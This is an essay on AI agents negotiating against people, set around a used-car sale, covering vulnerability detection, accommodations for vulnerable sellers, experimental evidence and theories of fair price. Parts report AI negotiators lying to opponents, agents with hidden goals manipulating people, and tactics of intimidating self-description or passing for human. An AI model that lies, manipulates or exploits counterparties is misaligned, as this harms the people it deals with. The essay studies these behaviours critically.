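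The customers in this study wanted advice, and the researchers did not measure whether real people would have followed it. But an AI negotiator always has a goal that conflicts with the counterparty's, so a developer who gives it a vulnerability detector and no rule about using it may only be helping it exploit people. A separate program could check the negotiator's messages for exploitation. The best one that Jiang and colleagues trained was right 83 per cent of the time, but it missed more exploitation when customers had disclosed a vulnerability, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies to such customers use many of the same words.

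### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of vulnerable sellers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for such a difficult judgment. If 50 of 1,000 sellers are vulnerable, the detector flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. About 70 per cent of the 135 flagged sellers are therefore not vulnerable.

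| Vulnerable sellers per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 530 | 424 | 47 | 106 | 90% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Nine in ten flags are correct in the last row, which uses the FCA's figure of 53 per cent, but only because the definition is so broad that the detector flags almost half of all sellers.

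A detector for a related problem also raises many false alarms. *Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a system that searches patients' transactions for signs of exploitation. In periods when patients had missed their medication, it caught 91 per cent of the exploitation, but 57 per cent of its flags were false. A version that did not use medication data caught 74 per cent, and 51 per cent of its flags were false.

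Tests need to include people who are not in trouble, or they can't measure false alarms. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in mental health conversations, includes people at no risk alongside others at risk of suicide or domestic violence.

False alarms matter less if the response to them is harmless. If the agent gives a flagged seller an extra day to decide, a mistake does the buyer little harm. If it gives every flagged seller $500, then in the first row of the table 70 per cent of the money goes to people who didn't need the protection. An agent can also avoid much of the guesswork by checking whether the seller understands the deal, for example by asking how much she expects to have left after the sale. Her answer would reveal a misunderstanding whether it came from grief, poor English or reading too fast.

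### Seven accommodations and the duty of loyalty

An AI negotiator owes its principal *loyalty*, which means pursuing his interests in the deal and not the other side's. The agent can accommodate a vulnerable seller in several ways, listed here roughly from the least to the most costly for the buyer:

1. Use plainer language.
2. Allow more time.
3. Repeat the key terms.
4. Suggest independent advice.
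5. Pass the conversation to a human.
6. Decline an advantage.
7. Decline the deal.

Plainer language does the buyer almost no harm and may save a sale, because confused people sometimes give up. It puts him at a disadvantage only if the seller's confusion was helping him.

Giving the owner more time is a risk for the buyer, since she may find a better offer while she thinks. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) notes that British financial firms must build "appropriate friction" into their services so that customers can understand and assess their options. A private buyer has no such duty, but waiting a day or two rarely does him much harm. If he needs a car by Monday, the agent can tell her so and look for another car in the meantime.

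Repeating the key terms costs the buyer nothing unless the seller has misunderstood them. Here the agent would write, "You'd receive $8,500 and pay the lender $1,200, which leaves you $7,300." She will probably refuse, and the buyer will have to pay at least $9,200 to match the dealer. That is $700 more than he hoped to pay, but he values the car at $10,000, so both of them can still gain from a deal. Loyalty doesn't require the agent to protect the $700, because the buyer could have saved it only by letting her believe something false about his offer.

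The agent can do all this for every seller, so it does not have to decide who is vulnerable or risk insulting a seller by guessing wrong.

Suggesting independent advice looks more disloyal, because a good adviser may tell the owner to ask for more. But even lawyers, whose duty of loyalty is demanding, may advise an unrepresented opponent to get a lawyer. The advice must be genuine. The Amadios relied on their son, who had his own reasons for wanting them to sign. In the Stubbings case, the lenders' law firm prepared certificates of independent advice and referred the borrower to the professionals who signed them. The High Court accepted that the certificates could be mere "window dressing". The agent therefore shouldn't choose the adviser or treat a ticked box as proof of genuine advice. For an ordinary car, a friend who knows about cars is enough, because a lawyer's fee could use up much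 of the surplus.

If the agent passes the conversation to a human, the buyer loses the convenience he wanted from an agent. A phone call may clear up a misunderstanding that twenty messages haven't, but the human is still on the buyer's side and may fail to protect the seller, as the bank manager failed to protect the Amadios. The buyer may also learn from the handover that the seller is grieving, which he could exploit. The agent could tell him only that she has misunderstood the loan and needs a slower conversation. But principals normally expect their agents to share what they learn, so the buyer should agree to this limit before the agent starts work.

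Declining an advantage conflicts more directly with the agent's loyalty to the buyer. Suppose the agent has cleared up the loan and offered $9,300. At midnight the owner writes that she can't face another message and that the buyer can have the car for $8,000. After paying off the loan she would have $6,800, which is $1,200 less than the dealer would give her. The dealer would take the car just as quickly, so she gains no convenience by accepting less. The agent should leave its $9,300 offer open and suggest that she answer in the morning, even though this may cost the buyer $1,300.

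He may object that she named the price and that he hired the agent to get good prices. But if he had read the message himself, he would have had strong reason to think she was in no state to judge her own interests, and having an agent doesn't change that. He can fairly expect to hear about this limit in advance, so he can negotiate for himself if he prefers.

The same reasoning doesn't cover a seller who understands the terms but badly needs the money. Judges accept that poverty can create a special disadvantage, but Mason's test requires that it seriously affect the seller's judgment, and a need for money alone may not do that.

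If an agent negotiating to buy a car declines the deal, the buyer loses everything he hoped to gain, so only a serious doubt about the owner's understanding justifies declining. If the owner asks when the buyer will bring the car back, she may not realise that she is selling it, and no price would fix that. The agent should then stop until someone with authority to act for her joins the conversation. Stopping also protects the buyer, because a court might undo the sale.

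### Respect, false claims and exclusion

These accommodations can be *paternalistic*, overriding people's choices for their own good. *Financial Management and the Rights of People with Disability* (Epstein, 2011) opens with the principle that a capable person may make whatever decision she likes about her property, "good or bad". The owner may want her husband's car gone, and she has the right to accept a poor price to be rid of it. Most of the accommodations respect that right by giving her information or time and leaving the choice to her. If she repeats her $8,000 offer the next day, with the figures in front of her and no sign of confusion, the agent may accept it, though a decent buyer might still pay more.

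Sellers may also lie. Anyone can type "I'm recently widowed and very confused", and an agent has no way to check. But a liar would gain little from most of these accommodations, which are clearer terms, another day and a suggestion to ask a friend. Even when the agent declines an advantage, it only keeps open a price that the buyer had already offered. Paying more because of hardship would reward lying, but the agent doesn't owe any seller a higher price, though the buyer can choose to offer one out of generosity. A seller might still claim confusion after the sale because she has found a better offer, so the agent should keep a record of the terms it repeated and her answers.

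The most worrying objection is that cautious firms will refuse to deal with anyone who seems vulnerable. If 50 of 1,000 sellers were vulnerable, a firm that refused everyone flagged by the invented detector would turn away 40 vulnerable people, some of whom might badly need the sale, and 95 others. The grieving owner would have to take the dealer's $8,000. If the agent instead explained the loan and bought the car for $9,300, she would have $8,100 left and the buyer would be $700 better off.

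## What experiments show about AI agents bargaining against people

Most evidence on anchors, deadlines and emotional appeals comes from people bargaining with people or software bargaining with software, so it does not measure how much an AI negotiator takes from a person. A few recent experiments do measure this, but they are easy to misread. An agent that gets a good price may have done no better than a human buyer would have, and it may not have tricked anyone.

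Suppose the agent buys the car for $8,500. It has *outperformed* a human buyer if a person with the same $10,000 limit, dealing with the same owner, would have paid more, say $8,800. It has *exploited an error* if part of its gain depends on a mistake the owner made by her own standards. Researchers can test for this by correcting the mistake, for instance by adding up a price the agent split into parts, and checking whether the gain shrinks.

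Outperforming human negotiators and exploiting biases can each happen without the other. An agent may save its buyer $300 because it has read every listing in the county and is willing to wait. Another may use decoy offers and still pay more than a person would, because it concedes too quickly. A study that reports only prices can therefore show outperformance but not exploitation, and only if it includes human buyers for comparison.

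### Head to head

Researchers had software bargain with people long before there were language models. Raz Lin and Sarit Kraus reviewed such programs in 2010 in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?*, and Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch introduced IAGO, an online platform for such negotiations, in 2016. Those agents followed strategies their designers had written, whereas a language model can haggle in ordinary prose without being given one.

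*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language model can out-negotiate people. Students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school tried to sell a small property to OpenAI's GPT-5 by text chat. Each side had a private limit, and the surplus was $200,000. In the 68 completed sales analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average. With the same share in the car sale, the buyer would pay about $8,794, compared with $9,000 at the midpoint.

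But no human played the buyer, so the experiment can't show that GPT-5 did better than a person would have. The buyer's role may have been the stronger one. In a separate but similar price negotiation between AI models, over a contractor's fee, the researchers' estimates imply that one role would win about 62 per cent of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent. An advantage of that size in the property sale would account for GPT-5's whole lead.

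A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning each student to play the recruiter or the candidate in a negotiation over seven terms of a job. In 40 sessions the students took 53.8 per cent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, so untrained people might have done worse.

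The students' incentives were also unusual. They could win $200 in a lottery for completing a deal, which rewarded them for agreeing but not for getting a good price, though they also had to analyse their own performance for the course. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments in which cash incentives made little difference to how people bargained. Still, people selling their own cars have more reason to hold out for a good price than students selling an imaginary building.

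The property sale provides little evidence on whether GPT-5 exploited students' errors. Half of the students faced GPT-5 with only basic instructions. The others faced a version that kept private notes on the students' priorities and limits, planned each message, and was told to use "strategic anchoring" early on. That version took 62.4 per cent of the surplus, compared with 58.1 per cent for the basic one. With 34 students in each group and such varied results, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more, so a 4-point gap is weak evidence that the two versions performed differently. Even a large gap would not have shown that anchoring caused it, because the versions differed in several ways and the basic one was free to anchor too.

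GPT-5 may also have lied to the students, but the researchers counted lies only when models bargained with each other. They used GPT-5 as the judge after checking its counts against those of human readers. In the price negotiation, GPT-5 with basic instructions told about 29 lies per 100 messages. The count includes false statements about its own limit, so some of these lies were bluffs that many negotiators consider acceptable. Lying did not seem to help much. In negotiations with several terms, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a gain of about 3 per cent of the surplus.

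A laboratory experiment in Osaka found a much milder agent. Fu and colleagues had 78 people play the three-round game from the first car-sale calculation ten times, dividing 100 points each time. They paid 40 yen a point for one of the ten games, chosen at random. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and the rest bargained with GPT-5.4, which received the rules but no advice on strategy. The AI's earnings went to nobody for half of the people who faced it, and might go to another participant for the other half.

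| | Facing a person | Facing AI | Facing AI whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Unequal opening offers that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Average earnings of people who made the first offer | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average earnings of people who received the first offer | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

When GPT-5.4 went first, it nearly always offered 40 points, which is close to what people offered each other and far above the 16 points that would be best in theory. People who went first earned more against the AI than against other people, partly because they offered it less. When the AI rejected an offer, its counteroffer would have given the person about 58 points on average, and in 40 of 41 cases would have left the AI with less than the offer it had refused.

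The last column is the closest to the car sale, because an AI negotiator's gains go to its principal. There, the AI earned about 58 points a round from its opening offers when it went first, compared with 51 for people who went first against other people. The AI apparently did better because participants didn't want to cost somebody else money. Sparing a stranger a loss is a reason to accept an offer, so accepting doesn't look like an error.

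By the last five rounds, people were also more willing to accept an unequal offer from the AI than from another person, and those who faced the AI reported less anger. An unequal offer from software may feel less like an insult. If so, a buyer's agent could open with a lower offer than the buyer could without the owner walking away. Each group had only 26 people, so this possibility still needs testing.

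According to Fu and colleagues' summary of *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers over a wholesale price and quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. But the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

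There was so little room for persuasion that the advantage probably came from calculation. It is hard to work out how much stock to risk, and some retailers may have got it wrong. An agent can gain from such a mistake without causing it, as it could with the owner of the rare car. Evidence that people lost money through errors would therefore not show whether the agent induced those errors, knowingly took advantage of them or simply made ordinary offers.

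### When people and models play separately

Other studies have people and models play the same game in separate groups. These studies can show how each group tends to bargain, but not what happens when people and models bargain with each other.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with real money at stake. Most colours were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of AI models, and with groups of copies of a purpose-built program that used accepted and rejected trades to work out what the chips were worth to the other players. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Google's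 Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both. The purpose-built program achieved between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in very different ways. People tended to propose trading one chip for one, and the others often refused. The language models made generous proposals, sometimes offering as many as five chips for each one they requested, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. A model this generous might do badly against a person who bargains hard, or it might prompt people to be generous in return. The study didn't test either possibility, because no model traded with a person.

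The purpose-built program is a useful reminder of how much an agent can gain without any psychology. It sent no messages, only offers. It inferred the other players' positions and asked for trades that favoured itself, and its frequent rejections did not stop it from getting the best results. (Its opponents were copies of itself, which accepted any trade that left them better off. People are fussier.)

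In *PieArena*, 23 pairs of students negotiating over a job reached an average of 87 per cent of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 per cent, while pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent. If GPT-5's skill carries over to dealings with people, a buyer's agent might spot more trades like the late handover. The car's owner could then get a smaller share of a larger surplus and still be better off than with a human buyer.

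*LLM Rationalis?* also belongs in this group. Vaccaro's competition and Anthropic's Project Deal are further removed, because no people bargained in either.

### Debt collectors and car buyers

There is less evidence from real transactions, and the best of it is unfavourable to AI. James Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied telephone calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting them to pay. Handing the borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, though, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to have missed later payments. The researchers suggest that the AI was worse at extracting promises that borrowers felt bound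 to keep.

Unlike the laboratory studies, this study involved real debts and a randomised comparison with people doing the same job. It is good evidence that these AI callers did not outperform humans, but not that they treated borrowers more fairly, since a caller can bully people and still collect very little. Getting someone to pay an existing debt also differs from agreeing a price, and voice systems have improved since the calls took place.

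Companies that sell negotiating agents tend to report savings without a proper comparison. CarEdge's figure doesn't show what the same customers would have saved by haggling in person. The reporter who tested Alibaba's Qwen did make that comparison, but only for a single purchase. A company as large as Walmart, which has used chatbots to negotiate with its suppliers, could run a much better test by randomly assigning suppliers to chatbots or human buyers and comparing the prices.

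### The effect of being called an AI

An agent's results also depend on whether the people it bargains with think it is an AI. To isolate this effect, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play in groups of three, with some players labelled on screen as human and others as AI, although all were people. Any two players in a group could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing.

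In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about £0.73 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.88 earned by those labelled as human. Other players left the "AI" players out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

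Telling some groups that the AI was acting on a person's behalf made no clear difference. The gap was £0.15 a round instead of £0.16. In Osaka, too, people offered the AI no more when its earnings might go to somebody, although they accepted its offers more readily. The car's owner may therefore concede less to a buyer's agent than to the buyer himself, even if she knows a person will pay the difference. That gives the buyer a reason to let his agent pass for human. It also makes GPT-5's 60 per cent more impressive, because the business students knew they were bargaining with a chatbot.

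Other findings about people's reactions to AI bargainers conflict. Fu and colleagues found no overall difference in how often people accepted unequal offers from a person and from an AI whose earnings went to nobody. But they cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from AI, and a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many people gave up money to face a human instead of an AI.

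The exact description of the opponent also matters. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people compete for a 100-point prize in an auction where both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping but only 5 by winning at 105, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize. Participants faced either another person or one of two small neural networks trained on human bids. The instructions, which were always truthful, identified the opponent, gave two equally likely types, or revealed nothing about it.

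Being told that the opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, whoever the opponent really was. Being told that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points. Being told only that it was "an AI" had no detectable effect.

The numbers don't carry over to a car sale, because an auction isn't a negotiation and these agents weren't language models. But the result suggests a tactic that would look like honesty. The agent could introduce itself as "an AI optimised to find the lowest price a seller will take", which might be true but might also discourage the owner from holding out, especially as Shen and Jin found that people adjust their counteroffers less when they think an algorithm is precise. Saying "I'm an AI agent working for the buyer" tells her what she needs to know and is less likely to intimidate her.

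### Do explicit tactics add anything?

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sahand Sabour and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that AI agents can manipulate people without instructions on how to do it, so developers may not prevent much manipulation by leaving such instructions out. In the study, 233 people discussed decisions with one of three AI agents. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, and the third had the same kind of hidden goal along with a set of psychological strategies for reaching it.

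In financial decisions, such as what to buy, 36 per cent of people shifted towards harmful options with the helpful agent, 62 per cent with the agent that had only a hidden goal, and 60 per cent with the agent that also had a list of tactics. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 13, 42 and 42 per cent. The hidden goal made a large difference, but adding the tactics made no detectable difference.

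This result has at least two possible explanations. The tactics may not work, in which case banning them would not leave a buyer worse off. Or the model, once given the goal, may have found similar tactics on its own, making a list of them redundant. The second explanation fits earlier studies in which agents told only to promote an option used customers' money troubles against them. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the explicit strategies.

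These participants thought the agent was advising them, whereas the car's owner knows, or should know, that it works for the buyer. Much of the harm from a hidden goal comes from people's misplaced trust in the agent, so the same agent would probably have less influence in an open negotiation. Even so, a developer can't prove that an agent doesn't manipulate people by showing that its instructions don't tell it to. The evidence has to come from what the agent writes to people when its goal is a low price.

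### Older models and newer ones

The language models in these experiments range from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, which Fu and colleagues tested in March 2026. Stronger models have come out since. Findings that AI had no advantage are the most likely to be out of date. GPT-5 did about as well as coached students in the job negotiation, but a newer model might beat them, and GPT-4o's tendency to give chips away is weak evidence of how today's agents behave.

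AI models have quickly improved at some of the skills that bargaining requires. For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate deals with several terms against each other. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2, released within a year of it, was right every time. An agent that can't do this calculation can't be relied on to trade a late handover against a lower price.

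A better model isn't always a tougher bargainer, however. In the price negotiation between models, GPT-5 took 63 per cent of the surplus, while the newer GPT-5.2 took 51 per cent, about the same as GPT-4.1. Liang and Xu found that swapping which company's model sold and which bought moved the split by 7 to 18 points, and that a capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the weakest seller against other companies' models. The patience written into the prompt accounted for most of the variation they could explain, so an agent's instructions may matter more to its owner than its general ability.

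The evidence on anchoring should last, because a new model doesn't make people better at ignoring a low first number. How people react to being told they are bargaining with an AI could change quickly as they get used to these agents. They may demand more from the next agent after meeting several that conceded easily, or stop expecting fairness after meeting several ruthless ones.

### The missing experiment

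None of these studies tests the same agent with and without bias-exploiting tactics on people who stand to lose real money. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They could give each participant a token, promise to redeem it for $8, and have an AI buyer offer up to $10 for it. Participants would keep whatever they received. The setup would match the car sale, with prices a thousandth as large.

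Each seller would face one of three buyers, chosen at random:

1. A plain agent, limited to genuine offers, refusals and claims that are true and relevant.
2. The same model, also free to use hopeless opening offers, decoys, needless deadlines and prices split into confusing parts.
3. A person with the same limit, paid according to the price.

Comparing the plain agent with the person would show whether the agent outperforms a human buyer, and comparing it with the agent that uses the tactics would show whether they help the buyer. Every seller would need the same facts about what such tokens sell for, because otherwise the tactics might only be exploiting sellers' ignorance of prices. Every seller should also read the same true statement that the buyer may be a person or an AI agent, so that differences in labeling don't affect the comparison.

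To find out whether the tactics work through errors, half of the sellers facing each agent would get a correction. A panel beside the chat would show each offer as a single net figure and mark any offer that was worse than another in every respect. Here are some invented results, scaled up to the price of the car:

| | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | $8,800 | $8,820 |
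| Agent with tactics | $8,500 | $8,770 |

The tactics lowered the price by $300 without the correction and by $50 with it, so $250 of the gain depended on mistakes that the panel fixed. If the price had stayed at $8,500 with the panel, the tactics would have worked in some other way, perhaps by wearing people down. The researchers could check for this by explaining the tactics a day later and letting sellers cancel the deal. Some people would cancel any deal in the hope of a better one, so the researchers would need to compare how often sellers cancel after facing the agent with tactics and after facing the agent without them.

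The experiment would need far more people than most of the head-to-head studies had. Results in the property sale had a standard deviation of about 18 per cent of the surplus. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 5 per cent of the surplus ($100 in the car sale) would take about 210 sellers per agent. Detecting that the correction changed the tactics' effect by the same amount would take about 420 sellers in each cell of the table, or nearly 1,700 in all, which is fewer than Godazgar and colleagues recruited.

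Deliberately manipulating people for research needs justification, but the harm here would be small. A seller could always redeem the token for $8, so nobody could miss out on more than $2, and the researchers could pay sellers the difference afterwards. The small sums are also a weakness, because people may be more careful when selling a car than a token. A smaller follow-up could test this by having people sell things they own.

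A marketplace could learn much the same thing by switching such tactics off in a random share of its conversations, which would reduce the pressure on some customers rather than add to it. Alibaba may already have the data, because FishBargain chose its tactics at random. If the company kept records, it could check whether buyers paid more after a warning that an item might soon sell out.

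## Whether unequal bargaining power is unfair

An AI negotiator could avoid every manipulative tactic and still leave the car's owner with little of the surplus. Suppose it opens at $8,100, tells her only things that are true and relevant, sets no deadline and waits. After two weeks she sells for $8,500, which gives her $500 of the $2,000 surplus and the buyer the rest. Many people would still think the price unfair, because she never had much chance of getting a better one from the software.

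### The complaint, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the complaint runs:

1. The agent is more patient, better informed and more skilled than the owner.
2. These advantages explain why the buyer gets most of the surplus.
3. The owner could not reasonably have matched them.
4. A deal is unfair if one side gets much more of the surplus through advantages that the other could not reasonably have matched.
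5. Therefore, the sale is unfair to the owner.

The agent is certainly more patient, and it probably knows more about prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents can work longer than people and take in large amounts of information at once, though they also make things up. It is harder to establish that the agent is more skilled. GPT-5 had no clear advantage over coached students in the job negotiation, but the owner has not been coached.

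These advantages explain the price only to the extent that the buyer would have paid more without them. If he could have haggled the price down to $8,800 himself, the agent accounts for only $300 of his $1,500 gain. The other $1,200 comes from ordinary facts about the sale, such as how few other people want the car.

The owner might also have matched some of the agent's advantages by asking a friend who knows about cars, or by pasting the messages into a free chatbot and asking how to reply. It is fair to expect this of her only if she knew what she was negotiating with and could get decent advice.

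The weakest part of the argument is the general claim that a deal is unfair when one side has an advantage the other can't match. A seller with savings can hold out longer than one without, and a charming buyer gets discounts that a shy one doesn't. If every such advantage made a deal unfair, hardly any haggled price would be fair. The argument therefore needs a standard for judging the price itself.

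### Wertheimer's competitive market

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. A later version of the entry separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from exploitation that benefits both sides. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made the second kind central to the subject with his 1996 book *Exploitation*. He argued that one person can take unfair advantage of another even when both agree to the deal and gain from it.

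John Locke discussed such a case in the 1690s, in which a ship that has lost all its anchors meets another with one to spare. The distressed crew would gain from buying the anchor at almost any price, but Locke thought the just price was what the seller would charge a ship that wasn't in distress.

Wertheimer's standard is more general. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains it in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, a deal is unfair if it divides the surplus differently from how a hypothetical competitive market would. In such a market, no buyer can profit from the owner's overdue bill or her dislike of haggling, because if one buyer held out for $8,500, another would offer her more.

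To apply this to the car, imagine five sellers and five buyers of similar cars who all know about each other's offers. Their limits are invented:

| Sellers would accept at least | Buyers would pay at most |
|---|---|
| $8,000 (the owner) | $10,000 (the agent's principal) |
| $8,400 | $9,700 |
| $8,800 | $9,400 |
| $9,200 | $9,000 |
| $9,600 | $8,600 |

At $8,500, all five buyers want a car but only two sellers will accept that price, so the buyers bid it up. At $9,100, three buyers and three sellers trade, and nobody has a reason to offer more or accept less. The competitive price is therefore about $9,100, which gives the owner $1,100 of the surplus. By Wertheimer's standard, the agent's price of $8,500 is unfair to her because it is $600 too low.

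If three more sellers join the market, each willing to accept $8,200 or less, there are five willing sellers and five willing buyers at $8,500, so the competitive price falls to about that amount. The agent pays the same price as before and its principal takes the same three-quarters of the surplus, but the deal is now fair. A party's share of the surplus is therefore poor evidence of exploitation unless we also know what similar things sell for.

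The standard applies to both sides. If the owner got $9,800 out of a buyer who was desperate for transport, she would be taking unfair advantage.

Critics think the standard accepts too much of the world as it is. Kuyumcuoğlu reports that Ruth Sample finds it conservative. Suppose a factory closes and half the town has to sell its cars, so the competitive price collapses. By Wertheimer's standard, a buyer who pays the new price exploits nobody. A defender can answer that a single buyer didn't close the factory and can't be responsible for repairing the town's finances. That seems right, though the sellers still have a serious complaint against somebody else about their poverty.

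On another account, desperation matters more than price. Guzman and Munger (2013), in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, call an exchange "euvoluntary", or truly voluntary, only if neither side is coerced by its circumstances, as someone dying of thirst would be. They argue that all truly voluntary exchanges are just, and so are all exchanges in competitive markets. Injustice can arise when a desperate person has only one possible trading partner. On their account, an owner who sells for $8,500 when a dealer has offered her $8,000 has probably suffered no injustice, but she might have if she had no dealer's offer and a bill due on Friday.

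Wertheimer's standard seems better for identifying an unfair price, and Guzman and Munger's for judging how much the unfairness matters. Someone who does $600 worse than the market price has only a mild grievance if they could comfortably have refused the deal.

### How can a welcome offer wrong someone?

The buyer had no duty to buy this car. If he had ignored the advertisement, the owner would have sold it to the dealer for $8,000 and would have had no complaint against him. Instead, she agreed to sell it to him for $8,500. He treated her better than he had to, so it is strange to think that he wronged her. Philosophers call this the *nonworseness problem*. If leaving someone alone is permissible, how can a deal that she accepts and gains from be worse?

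One response is that it can't. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people probably consent validly in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent changes what others may do to them, many of these deals are not wrong. Someone who accepts this can still condemn the captain with the spare anchor by arguing that a crew facing shipwreck can't validly consent. That argument is much harder to make for the car's owner, who had two weeks to think and another offer.

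Wertheimer himself rejected the inference. Some duties bind only people who choose to act. In an example from the philosopher Joe Horton, a man may refuse to rescue two children from a collapsing building if he would lose his arms doing so. But if he accepts that loss and could save both, it would be wrong to save only one, even though saving one is better than saving neither. Similarly, the buyer may be free to refuse to deal with the owner but not to deal with her unfairly. The comparison is imperfect because the rescuer loses nothing more by saving the second child, while paying the competitive price would cost the buyer $600.

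Another reply is to compare rules instead of single deals. The puzzle compares buying at $8,500 with not buying. But a developer chooses how an agent will behave in every negotiation, and most sales would still happen if the agent settled closer to the market price. Sellers as a group are therefore worse off under the tougher rule, even if each gains from her own sale. This seems the best answer for AI negotiators, although it gives the developer more responsibility than the individual buyer.

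A deal may be unfair even if nobody should prevent it. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends this view for jobs that exploit workers who accept them and benefit from them. If a car website barred agents from paying less than $9,100, this buyer might leave, and the owner would be left with the dealer's $8,000. She can reasonably complain about the price without wanting anyone to block the sale.

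### Professionals have always had the edge

Society already tolerates unequal bargaining power. Car dealers bargain every day, large companies can wait longer than their customers, and people with money hire good lawyers. A defender of the agent can therefore ask why software should meet a higher standard. If the owner had sold to a professional trader at $8,500, few people would have called it a scandal.

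The comparison shows that the agent's advantage is not a new kind of wrong, but it doesn't show that the old advantages were fair. People didn't simply accept those advantages. American lawyers, for instance, have special duties towards people who have no lawyer.

The biggest change is that a bargaining advantage has become cheaper. A human negotiator who charged $60 an hour and spent five hours on the car would cost $300, which is all that the agent gained over the buyer's own haggling, so hiring one would be pointless. Professional skill therefore used to appear mainly in large deals and among people who traded for a living. When two private individuals haggled over a used car, both were usually amateurs. Cheap software now gives one of them professional skill that doesn't tire, in a sale where nobody expects it.

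Scale also matters, both because small gains add up and because sellers lose the benefit of variation among buyers. A seller who meets a tough human buyer can hope that the next will be softer. Suppose the car's owner hears from five people whose final offers are spread evenly between $8,400 and $9,200. The best of the five will average about $9,070. If all five use the same agent with the same instructions, and it always stops at $8,500, her best offer will be $8,500. An experienced seller would push the price higher by telling each agent about the others and letting them bid, but a novice may conclude that the car is worth $8,500.

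This kind of repetition also makes it easier to say who is responsible. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, cites the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's remark that people could bear market prices because nobody in particular had set them. If one company's agent settles thousands of prices in the same way, sellers can blame that company.

### An agent for everyone

If the problem is that only one side has an agent, the obvious remedy is to give the other side one. The owner's agent could wait as long as the buyer's, look up the same sales and reply while she sleeps. Two equally good agents might bring the price back to around $9,100. They might also find trades, such as a late handover, that neither person would have considered.

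The remedy works less well if the agents are unequal. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, the experiment in which its models traded employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real trades, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

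For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so they may not have looked very hard at the prices. But if the owner's agent sold her car for $400 less than a better one would have, she would probably never find out, so she would have no reason to switch.

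Instructions mattered much less. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After allowing for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale.

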